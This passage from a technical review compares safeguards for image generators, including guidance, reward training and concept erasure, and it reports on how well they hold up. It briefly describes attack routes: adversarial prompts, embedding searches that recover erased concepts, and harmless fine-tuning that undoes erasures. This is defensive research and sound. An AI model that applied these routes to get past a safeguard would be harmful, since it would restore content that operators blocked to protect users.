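$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{user}} + \gamma(\tau - p)\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

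Their settings are $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = -15$. Suppose $\Delta v$ points along $(1, 0)$. A velocity of $(-20, 5)$ has $p = -20$, which is 5 below $\tau$, so the correction is $3 \times 5 = 15$ and the new velocity is $(-5, 5)$. A velocity of $(-10, 5)$ stays unchanged because its $p$ is above $\tau$. This selectivity matters for image quality. When Zhang and colleagues applied a correction at every step regardless of the prompt, only 22 exposed body parts remained in images from the 4,703 I2P prompts, but FID almost doubled, from 21.3 to 41.5.

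The full method needs two extra predictions per step for each blocked concept, so blocking one concept triples the time. Zhang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One applies corrections only in the first eight of 28 steps. The other calculates $\Delta v$ in advance from two prompts and stores the average for each step.

| Version | Exposed body parts | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
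| No safeguard | 605 | 21.3 | 5.45 |
| Full method | 146 | 21.7 | 16.37 |
| First eight steps only | 212 | 22.2 | 8.56 |
| Stored directions | 226 | 25.3 | 5.49 |

Older guidance methods transferred poorly to FLUX. From a starting count of 605 body parts, SAFREE left 440. SLD's official presets had almost no effect, except for the strongest, which left 362. A retuned version of SLD left 218 but blurred the pictures. The differential method beat every fine-tuned model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison did not include the UnHype hypernetwork, which left only 32 from the same starting count.

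Blocking more concepts can also degrade images of other objects. With one object blocked, a classifier recognised 86.3% of the other objects, but with three blocked it recognised only 71.7%. The order in which an operator adds the concepts does not change the corrections, but their effects can still accumulate. Each concept also adds two predictions per step, so ten concepts would need 21 predictions per step instead of one, and an image would take nearly two minutes.

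### Guidance on a model that has already been through erasure

An operator could fine-tune the model first and then use guidance to catch any harmful content that remains. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this combination often helps little and can make things worse. They added SLD or SAFREE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 models fine-tuned with DUO, a method that learns from pairs of unsafe and safe images.

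This is probably because both safeguards depend on the model's response to words such as "nudity", and erasure has removed that response. In the example above, safe self-distillation lowers the prediction for the concept's name from 0.5 to the empty-prompt value of 0.2. The safety term in SLD's formula is then zero, even though an adversarial prompt may still produce the concept. After ESD, the term points the opposite way, so subtracting it could push some numbers back towards the concept.

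Shin and colleagues' repair replaces the words with a vector that still produces the concept in the erased model. They freeze the weights and search for the embedding that best explains a set of harmful pictures $x$:

$$c_* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy version of $x$. Attackers use the same search to recover erased concepts. Here, SLD or SAFREE uses the result as the thing to avoid. The search takes about 15 minutes per model, and Shin and colleagues used 77 pictures for nudity.

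The table shows the percentage of 95 adversarial prompts that produced no detected nudity. The four models differ in how close training kept them to the original model.

| Erased model | No guidance | SLD | SLD, repaired | SAFREE | SAFREE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the original | 90 | 95 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Second | 93 | 94 | 98 | 84 | 97 |
| Third | 72 | 72 | 99 | 68 | 96 |
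| Closest to the original | 44 | 48 | 94 | 57 | 95 |

"Ineffective" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. On violence, ordinary SLD raised the defence success rate of the most lightly erased model from 19% to 58%, presumably because that model still responded to words for violence. The repair improved defence in every case, but it also made the pictures differ more from the original model's. Some of that change is unavoidable, since removing nudity changes a picture.

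For a newly identified harm, the repair requires some of the work that guidance was supposed to avoid, because someone has to collect harmful pictures and run the search. Some evidence suggests that the search need not be repeated for every version, since an embedding from one of the four models also worked on the others. The conflict may also matter less for harms that nobody has erased yet. Shin and colleagues guided each model away from the concept that had already been erased from it, but a model that still responds to a new harm's name should also respond to guidance away from that harm.

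Another way around the conflict is to measure the concept with a separate network. EGLOCE, the method of Ahn and colleagues, estimates at some of the steps what the finished picture will look like and compares this estimate, using CLIP, with the unwanted concept $h$ and the user's prompt $c$. It then adjusts the noisy latent to lower the first similarity and raise the second:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \nabla_{z_t}\left[\lambda_1 \cos(x_0, h) - \lambda_2 \cos(x_0, c)\right]$$

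where $x_0$ stands for the CLIP embedding of the estimated picture, and $h$ and $c$ for those of the two texts. EGLOCE repeats this adjustment three times at each chosen step. On a model edited with RECE, it cut the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 12.7% to 2.5%. On a model fine-tuned with ESD, three of five attack sets became less successful and two slightly more.

The gains on top of SAFREE are less certain. The main results show improvements on all five attack sets, but the supplement reports that EGLOCE's default settings give almost exactly the same rates as SAFREE alone. Ahn and colleagues also found that EGLOCE can lower the CLIP score through tiny changes that leave the picture looking the same, and it had little effect on artists' styles.

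### Checking the picture and replacing part of it

A safeguard can also check the image during generation. InGuard first grades the prompt using the generator's own text embeddings. It refuses clearly unsafe prompts, alters the embeddings of borderline ones, and checks an estimate of the image partway through generation. On five models with public weights, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe. When the image check stopped generation early, it saved at least half of the denoising steps. But the prompt grader and image check are trained classifiers, so a new kind of harm would probably require new training data, even though the generator stays the same.

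*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents ReVision, a method that edits the picture after it is complete. A general vision-language model looks for prohibited content and marks roughly where it is. An image editor then replaces that content, guided by a description of the original, a description of a safe version, and the words that differ between them. For example, "naked woman" might become "clothed woman". On its own, the editor sometimes changed a bystander too, so ReVision confines its edits to the marked area.

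Singh and colleagues built a benchmark of 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev. Half contain a single prohibited item, and the rest contain two or three items, some of them harmless. ReVision reduced nudity detections to zero, and in a human study the share of prohibited content that people could recognise fell from 96% to 10%. In the images with several items, a measure of unwanted background change fell from 0.166 to 0.058.

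ReVision needs only the finished picture, so it works with any generator, including one that has already had concepts erased. Its weak points are detection and accurate editing. Singh and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to discredit the service by composing scenes in which the safeguard damages harmless content.

### A cost per concept or a cost per image

Erasure costs processor time once for each new concept, while guidance costs some on every image. If one erasure takes $F$ seconds and guidance adds $\Delta$ seconds per image, the two cost the same after

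$$n^* = \frac{F}{\Delta}$$

images. If the developer instead repeats the whole list of $k$ concepts from the original weights at each request, the break-even number is $kF/\Delta$ images before the next request. For a method like Zhang and colleagues', $\Delta$ itself grows in proportion to $k$, so the list length cancels out and the answer is again $F$ divided by the added time for one concept.

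Suppose, hypothetically, that erasing a concept takes one hour and that guidance adds two seconds per image for a list of ten concepts. Erasing all ten again would take 36,000 seconds, so the break-even point is 18,000 images. A service that generates 100,000 images before the next request would use about 56 processor-hours on guidance, compared with ten on erasure. A small studio that generates 1,000 would use about 33 minutes on guidance, compared with the same ten hours on erasure.

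The value of $\Delta$ is uncertain. SLD makes three predictions per step instead of two, which should increase generation time by about half, and Upman and colleagues report timings consistent with this. But in the tests of example-based guidance, SLD took more than three times as long as the unguarded model. The two results probably differ because of software and hardware, and the difference could move the break-even point by a factor of four or five.

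If guidance adds two seconds to each image, it uses more processor time than a 13-second closed-form edit after only seven images. Guidance therefore makes most sense when a fast response matters more than saving processor time. An operator could use it to block a new harmful concept on the day someone reports it, then remove it after the next batch of erasures. Without guidance, the concept would remain available until that batch.

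### Whoever runs the model can leave the safeguard out

Like Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, all of these methods are extra code around an unchanged model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave that code out without an adversarial prompt or further training.

The protection is therefore useful mainly when the operator and the user are different people. Singh and colleagues assume that users can send prompts and pictures to a company's server but can't access the generator or the safeguard. A school that hosts an open model for its pupils could use guidance in the same way.

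## Can one round of safety training cover harms that nobody listed?

Training an image generator to avoid one kind of harm can reduce others too. But nobody has shown that reward-based safety training protects against a kind of harm missing from both the training prompts and the system that rates the images. The most ambitious attempt, SafeDiffusion-R1, trained mainly on prompts for nudity and also cut violent, hateful and shocking images by more than half, but the phrases that defined "safe" for its rating system already mentioned violence, gore and weapons.

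### Training on ratings

Methods such as ESD and Concept Ablation train the network to match a set prediction for each target concept, but reward-based training doesn't need these predictions. The model generates several images for a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the optimiser changes the weights to make the higher-rated images more likely. The scorer can be any program that turns an image into a number, so in principle it could rate safety in general.

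SafeDiffusion-R1, which Kumar and colleagues published in May 2026, uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes 16 images for each prompt, and GRPO compares each image's reward $r_k$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If four images have rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, their scores $A_k$ are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The scores depend only on differences within the group, so a prompt whose images all get extreme rewards does not dominate training.

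To make an image more likely, the optimiser needs to know how probable it was. Each denoising step here includes some random noise, so the step from $z_t$ to $z_{t-1}$ has a definite probability:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the step the model would take without the noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. Training moves $\mu_\theta$ towards the steps that produced better-than-average images and away from the others. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the earlier model keep the changes small.

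### Where SafeDiffusion-R1 gets its reward

The reward starts from how well a picture matches its prompt, according to HPSv2, a CLIP-style network trained on people's preferences. For a prompt that asks for nudity, this alone would reward nudity. Kumar and colleagues therefore define a direction $v$ that leads from unsafe to safe. They average the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", subtract the average for three sexual phrases, such as "pornographic material", and scale the result to length 1. If a prompt's embedding $z_T$ points away from $v$, they shift it before comparing it with the image embedding $z_I$:

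$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to answer an unsafe request with a safer picture.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, $v = (0, 1)$, and the prompt is at $(0.96, -0.28)$. Without the shift, an explicit picture at the same point would score 1.00 and a clothed version at $(0.96, 0.28)$ would score 0.84. The shift moves the prompt to about $(0.97, 0.22)$. The explicit picture then scores 0.87 and the clothed one almost 1.00, so training favours the clothed one.

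The formula also suggests how the training could cover unlisted harms. The shift adds a reward proportional to $z_I \cdot v$, which favours any image that HPSv2 places on the safe side of this direction. If bloody pictures lie on the unsafe side along with sexual ones, training may discourage both. But a fake photograph of a politician at an ordinary meeting could look harmless, and this reward would not discourage it.

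### Fresh images instead of a fixed dataset

Safe-DPO, an earlier method, learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected images. As training removes the most obvious failures, such a dataset may stop representing the failures that remain. SafeDiffusion-R1 trains online. It generates new images from the current model throughout training, and the scorer rates them.

Kumar and colleagues argue that online training also protects the model's other abilities, but their comparison does not isolate this benefit. I2P prompts produced 425 nudity detections with Safe-DPO and 31 with SafeDiffusion-R1, but Safe-DPO ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SafeDiffusion-R1 on version 1.4, and the two methods have different training objectives.

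The main training set has about 1,900 prompts for nudity, written with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about counting, colours and the positions of objects. Training changes only a LoRA adapter with about 2.4 million weights. It takes about 72 GPU-hours, roughly as long as 80 ESD erasures at 53 minutes each, though on different processors. One round of general safety training therefore saves computing time only if it replaces many separate erasures.

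The choice of reward matters a great deal. When Kumar and colleagues penalised images for matching unsafe prompts, nudity almost disappeared, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5 and the pictures lost their structure. The model had learned to avoid the penalty by producing meaningless pictures. When safety was defined more broadly, using a more varied set of safe phrases written by ChatGPT, the model scored only 10.8% on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, compared with 42.1% for the original model.

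### Results on seven kinds of harm

I2P's prompts fall into seven categories. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16, an automated classifier, labeled inappropriate. The last column is for a version whose reward used only the unsafe phrases.

| Category | Original model | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
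| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 33.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that 18.07% of images were inappropriate overall and that nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, but these figures come from different versions of the model. The version with the 18.07% rate had 31 nudity detections, while the one with 15 detections produced inappropriate images 33.4% of the time. The best result on nudity therefore came with much weaker protection against other harms.

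Results on image quality were mixed. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311, but FID on everyday prompts worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, compared with 40.7 for ESD and 37.4 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images and regard it as a shift in the kind of picture, not necessarily a loss of quality. The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but the harmless training prompts closely resemble that test. Training on nudity prompts alone gave a score of 44.1%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the extra prompts.

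### Did the training really generalise?

Kumar and colleagues describe the results outside the sexual category as strong generalisation to harms beyond the training data. The training prompts support this description, but the reward only partly does. Although the unsafe prompts contained no violence, the scorer's definition of safety already excluded it, since two of the five safe phrases are "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". It is also not entirely clear which prompts were used to train the main model, because Kumar and colleagues elsewhere call a version trained on prompts for several harms their primary choice.

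Some evidence still points to real transfer. Neither set of phrases mentions hate or self-harm, yet the rates for both fell by about two thirds. The version with only unsafe phrases is more informative because those phrases were all sexual. Its rate for violence fell from 46.3% to 32.0%, and its rate for shocking content fell by more than half, but harassment and illegal activity became slightly more common. This suggests that training against sexual content reduces some other harms but not all of them.

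Another explanation is that the model now draws blander pictures in general. That would lower Q16's ratings in many categories even if the model had learned nothing about hate or self-harm, and it would fit the worse FID. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe, in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, how Q16 judges images by their CLIP embeddings. The reward network belongs to the same family, so the two may miss the same harmful images.

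### New wordings and new kinds of harm

Papers use "unseen" and "out of distribution" for tests of very different difficulty. For a model trained to avoid nudity, "unclothed" is only a new wording for the same harm. For a model trained to avoid other kinds of violence, a guillotine is a new example of a familiar harm. Forged identity documents would be a new kind of harm for either model.

Many tests stay close to the training data. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) leave the generator unchanged and train a small network that sets, at every fifth denoising step, how strongly to steer away from unsafe content. They trained it on 200 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories and tested it on other prompts from the same categories. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe images fell from 41% to 21%, and from 49% to 17% when the prompts were adversarial.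 They also checked the results with Q16, which they had not used in training. The results are good evidence that the method works on new wordings, but the test included no new categories of harm.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests 21 harmful concepts that its training set excludes, including burning crosses and guillotine executions, but all of them belong to the seven categories used in training. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), which concerns a different type of image generator, builds its safeguard from violence prompts and tests it on blood, weapons, brutality and cruelty. Its overall harm score fell from 0.48 to 0.35, but the test concepts are all closely related to violence.

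Such tests are useful because attackers constantly find new wordings and examples. But they provide little evidence about whether a developer still has to add to the list when someone identifies an entirely different harm.

### Reward training that still names each concept

Reward-based training does not have to aim at safety in general. *FlowErase-RL* also uses GRPO, but on FLUX.1 Schnell and for one named concept at a time. For nudity, its reward combines a detector's scores with CLIP's measure of how well the picture $x$ matches a version of the prompt without nudity, $c'$:

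$$r = a\,\text{neutral}(x) + b\,\text{sensitive}(x) + g\,\text{CLIP}(x, c')$$

where $a$ and $g$ are positive and $b$ is negative. For objects and artists' styles, only the last term remains. The developer therefore still has to name each concept and, for nudity, find a detector for it.

*FlowErase-RL* alternates this reward with one that protects unrelated prompts. It spends more batches on protection when erasure is going well and fewer when erasure gets worse. On I2P prompts, it cut nudity detections from 602 to 53, and the paper reports the remaining 8.8% as the attack success rate. FID stayed about the same, going from 22.0 before training to 21.3 after.

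The results were much worse when the same method erased 12 concepts together. *FlowErase-OPD* reports 168 nudity detections and an FID of 64.7 for that run. Its own solution is to train a separate expert for each concept with FlowErase-RL and then combine the 12 experts in one LoRA adapter. The combined model, called the student, generates images itself, and at each denoising step it learns to match what the relevant expert would do:

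$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_\theta(z_t) - \mu_k(z_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the student's next step and $\mu_k$ is the expert's. For everyday captions, the original model acts as the teacher, which helps preserve other abilities. The procedure also trains more on the concepts that are hardest to erase.

The student's images had 66 nudity detections, slightly more than the 53 for the nudity expert alone, and its FID was 21.1. Across I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts, its average attack success rate was 6.1%, compared with 8.7% for the nudity expert and 23.8% for the model trained on all 12 concepts at once. Combining experts therefore works much better than training one model on many rewards. But a thirteenth concept would need another expert and, presumably, another round of combination, so the method still depends on a list of harms.

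### Letting people define the harm

Human Feedback Inversion, a 2024 method, addresses a different weakness of lists, which is that a word such as "bleeding" may not capture what people find disturbing. The researchers generate images from prompts containing the target word and ask people to judge them. For nudity, people answer yes or no. For less clear-cut concepts, they rank several images, and a small network learns a score $R$ by maximising

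$$\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x^+) - R(x^-))}}$$

where $x^+$ is the image that people ranked as showing more of the concept and $x^-$ the other. The method then takes the 50 highest-scoring images and finds a word embedding that reproduces what they have in common. This learned embedding replaces the concept's name in an ordinary erasure method.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* reports that most methods worked better when they erased an embedding learned from human judgments instead of the concept's name. With safe self-distillation, the share of unsafe images from the "body" prompts fell from 2.8% to 0.3%. For "bleeding", the researchers tested the model on I2P's whole "shocking" category. Q16 flagged 65.8% of the original model's images, 30.8% after they erased the word, and 23.4% after they erased the learned embedding. Erasing one named concept can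 therefore reduce harmful images across a broader category, and using human judgments can reduce them somewhat further.

Five people gave 650 responses about nudity within three hours. They agreed only moderately, though, and the paper warns that strong disagreement could undermine the method. People's ratings define the boundary of a harm more precisely, but someone must already have suspected that harm and written prompts for it.

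### Holding out a whole category

Xue and colleagues come closest to a proper test of unlisted harms. They used two methods, ESD and EraseDiff, to fine-tune FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on six I2P categories, then tested the models on the seventh, sexual content. They also ran SAFREE with keywords from the same six categories. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

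| Method | FLUX, sexual | FLUX, all seven | SD 3.5, sexual | SD 3.5, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16.5 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 45.7 |
| SAFREE | 20.5 | 30.1 | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| EraseDiff | 15.9 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 45.1 |
| ESD | 15.4 | 23.1 | 19.9 | 35.9 |

The FLUX results are weak evidence about generalisation, because neither fine-tuning method had much effect even on the categories it was trained on. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, ESD cut sexual images by a third, a larger proportional drop than in any of the six training categories. This looks like transfer to a category it was not trained on, but a general loss of image quality could also explain it, and Xue and colleagues do not report image quality for this model.

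SafeDIG steers the model's internal activations using features learned from pairs of harmful and safe prompts. Its main results are not a held-out test, because it adapts to a small set of examples from the new category. In an ablation on FLUX, steering the middle layers without any sexual examples left 16.2% of images for sexual prompts unsafe, almost the same as with no safeguard. After adaptation, the figure was 11.8%. Steering the text encoder without examples left only 13.9% unsafe, but the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts rose from 44.6% to 50.1%. Results were similarly mixed when violence was the held-out category.

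A fair test of reward-based safety training would have to exclude a whole harm category from both the scorer and the training prompts. For SafeDiffusion-R1, that means deleting "non-violent", "gore" and "weapons" from the safe phrases before testing on violence. For other methods, it means leaving the category out of the detector's training data or the human ratings. HPSv2 will still have learned something about violence from its own training, but the developer would not have specified that violence is unsafe.

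Removing a category by its label may miss similar content filed under other labels. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that datasets label harms inconsistently, for example by using "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably. I2P prompts can carry several labels, so a prompt filed under "shocking" may also contain violence. The review sorts prompts into 18 classes of harm, which would allow a more varied test than I2P's seven.

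The judge, unlike the scorer, must be able to recognise the missing harm. Xue and colleagues warn that very low rates in unusual categories may mean only that the detectors fail to detect the harm. Researchers would also need to check similar but harmless concepts, such as boxing when the missing category is violence.

No published test of reward-based safety training appears to meet these conditions. Such a test could train SafeDiffusion-R1 seven times, leaving out a different I2P category each time. This would take about 500 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

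## Does an erased concept stay erased when the model is fine-tuned or replaced?

An erased concept often does not stay erased. Fine-tuning an edited model on harmless pictures can bring back much of what the developer erased, and a new base model has none of the earlier erasures. A developer may therefore have to pay for the same erasure several times.

### Harmless pictures can undo an erasure

People often fine-tune image generators to teach them a style, a product or a pet. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, tested how this affects an earlier erasure. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with safe self-distillation, then fine-tuned the edited models on three sets of anime-style pictures: Pokémon, Naruto and drawings from the website Danbooru. They checked by hand that none of the training pictures showed exposed body parts, though they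 chose Danbooru drawings that were close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The table gives the percentage of generated images with exposed body parts. "Adapters" means both the erasure and the later fine-tuning used LoRA. The "separate adapters" rows give the results for the paper's remedy.

| Erasure method | Weights trained | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
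| None | – | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | All | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD | Adapters | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD | Separate adapters | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Safe self-distillation | All | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| Safe self-distillation | Adapters | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Safe self-distillation | Separate adapters | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The increase in nudity must come from undoing the erasure, not from the pictures themselves, because the same fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate for the unedited model. Nudity returned within the first few hundred steps, before the model had picked up the anime style. Even five training pictures were enough to weaken the erasure, and larger sets weakened it more over time.

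Lee, Mai and colleagues found that concepts vanish abruptly as the weights move from the original model's to the erased model's. A small step back may therefore be enough to restore a concept, which fits how quickly erased concepts return.

There is less evidence for FLUX. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, the share of FLUX.1 images with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures contained no signatures. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs knows whether the company had suppressed signatures. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a more direct test, which fine-tuned FLUX after a deliberate safety edit. Of 43 images rated safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after fine-tuning, though not necessarily to "unsafe".

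### Training the two adapters separately

With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the final weights are

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

where $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the safety adapter and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ an adapter trained for the new task with the safety adapter in place. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the task adapter from the original model, the model drew less nudity, even when prompts asked for it. The task adapter had apparently learned part of the reverse of the safety adapter.

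A test with five photographs of sneakers supports this. Researchers trained one adapter on the photographs with the safety adapter attached and another without it, then added each to the original model. The model produced harmful images 62% of the time with the first adapter and 32% with the second.

Their remedy, Modular LoRA, is to detach the safety adapter, train the task adapter on the original model, and add both at the end:

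$$W^* = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^*$$

Suppose safety training lowers one weight from 5 to 2, and the new task works best with that weight at 4.5. Fine-tuning the safe model raises the weight by 2.5, which undoes most of the safety change. Fine-tuning the original model instead lowers the weight by 0.5, and adding this change and the safety change to the original weight gives $5 - 3 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

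With ESD, exposed body parts appeared in an average of 6.1% of images across the three picture sets after training with separate adapters, compared with 17.1% after ordinary adapter training. Separate adapters worked less well on a broader set of harmful prompts, for which the Q16 classifier flagged 41.4% of images before fine-tuning, 66.6% after ordinary adapter training and 48.7% with separate adapters. The model learned new subjects about as well as before.

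Kim and colleagues call this an "intermediate solution". It suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can keep the unedited model and the safety adapter private. A developer who releases weights would have to publish the unedited model so that others could train on it, and they could then leave the safety adapter off.

### Closed-form edits last longer

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning the model after each erasure on other concepts of the same kind, such as other celebrities. For five of the methods, the table shows the percentage of images that still showed the erased content before and after this fine-tuning.

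| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

UCE, the closed-form edit, hardly changed after fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because it maps the concept's name directly to a general one and changes only the cross-attention weights. Its stability on unsafe content means little, though, because UCE had left most of that content in place. Models with closed-form edits can also produce harmful images after fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety after harmless fine-tuning, includes such images from a model that was edited with RECE and then fine-tuned.

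For ESD, more of the erased content returned as the number of erased concepts grew, which is a problem for developers who keep adding concepts to erase. The other six methods did not show this pattern. Some erased objects also appeared when the prompt did not ask for them. In one example, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car, one of the erased objects.

To explain how unrelated pictures can do this, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model. Erasure removes the concept from certain directions in the model. If it does so completely, the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in those directions has a size of at least

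$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the picture that survives the added noise, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those used in fine-tuning. With $\alpha_t = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.36$, the minimum is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the erased directions too, unless the overlap is zero. But $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap for any fine-tuning direction, so a single direction with none makes the bound zero, even if others overlap heavily. The result shows how a concept can return, but does not predict how much of it will.

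### Making an erasure harder to undo

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, argue that researchers should test whether an erasure persists, in addition to how well it works and what else it damages. They erased "gun" from a model, then used three common fine-tuning methods to teach it a particular dog from four photographs. When they had erased the concept with ESD, the share of successful attempts to generate a gun rose from 2% to between 6% and 24% after fine-tuning. With UCE, it rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%.

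SHACE relies on the fact that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. It finds the 30 most stable heads and freezes them while it erases the concept, so that the erasure does not depend on parts of the model that later training tends to restore. With SHACE, the gun rate was 0% before fine-tuning and between 2% and 6% after it.

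Freezing heads clearly helped, since the rate rose to 34% without it. The choice of heads mattered less than the theory suggests. The rate after fine-tuning was 4% whether the frozen heads were 30 random ones or the 30 least stable. Freezing the stable heads did better only against adversarial prompts, where the rate was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. The basic rates all differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 images per test, so the difference between 4% and 6% may be a single image.

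Other methods try to protect the model against relearning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) trains it so that relearning an erased concept also damages related harmless ones. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) continues training an erased model for 100 steps, but removes the part of each update that would affect concepts resembling the target. Aladawi, Alam and Karray, who developed this second method, report that it takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for meta-unlearning.

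Aladawi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models in ten stages and counted a concept as revived when, among other conditions, a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images. For Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-u, the peak recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. They call this complete protection, but it is only just below their threshold. Golf balls still returned, though later than before. Objects that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, protected the erasure better than other sports balls did. Aladawi and colleagues also state that the method guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but this does not follow, because the restriction applies only during the 100 extra steps and not during later fine-tuning.

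None of these methods offers a guarantee if someone trains the model on the erased concept itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Is the knowledge gone or only harder to reach?

An erased concept could hardly return so quickly if the model had lost it completely. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce pictures of the concept at all. Bayes' rule helps to separate the two:

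$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Avoidance disrupts $p(c \mid x)$, the link between a picture $x$ and the concept's name $c$, while removal lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of the concept, whatever the prompt.

They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artists' styles, using ordinary prompts and several tests for traces of the concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The second column shows results from the test that generally found the most traces.

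| Method | Ordinary prompts | Test for traces | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account. This is slightly surprising for ESD, which is designed to make pictures of the concept less probable but trains only the model's response to the concept's name.

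Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on pictures of the concept, best fits the description of removing a concept. Task Vector, which trains the model to generate the concept more readily and then changes the original weights in the opposite direction, mostly fits it too. STEREO and RECE are harder to classify because each passed some tests and failed others.

The images a model generates in place of an erased concept are another clue to whether the concept was removed or only avoided. As the erasure gets stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tend to settle on one substitute, while ESD produces more varied images. Lu and colleagues expected this because, after removal, the concept's name can still guide the model to the nearest thing it can generate. They note that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

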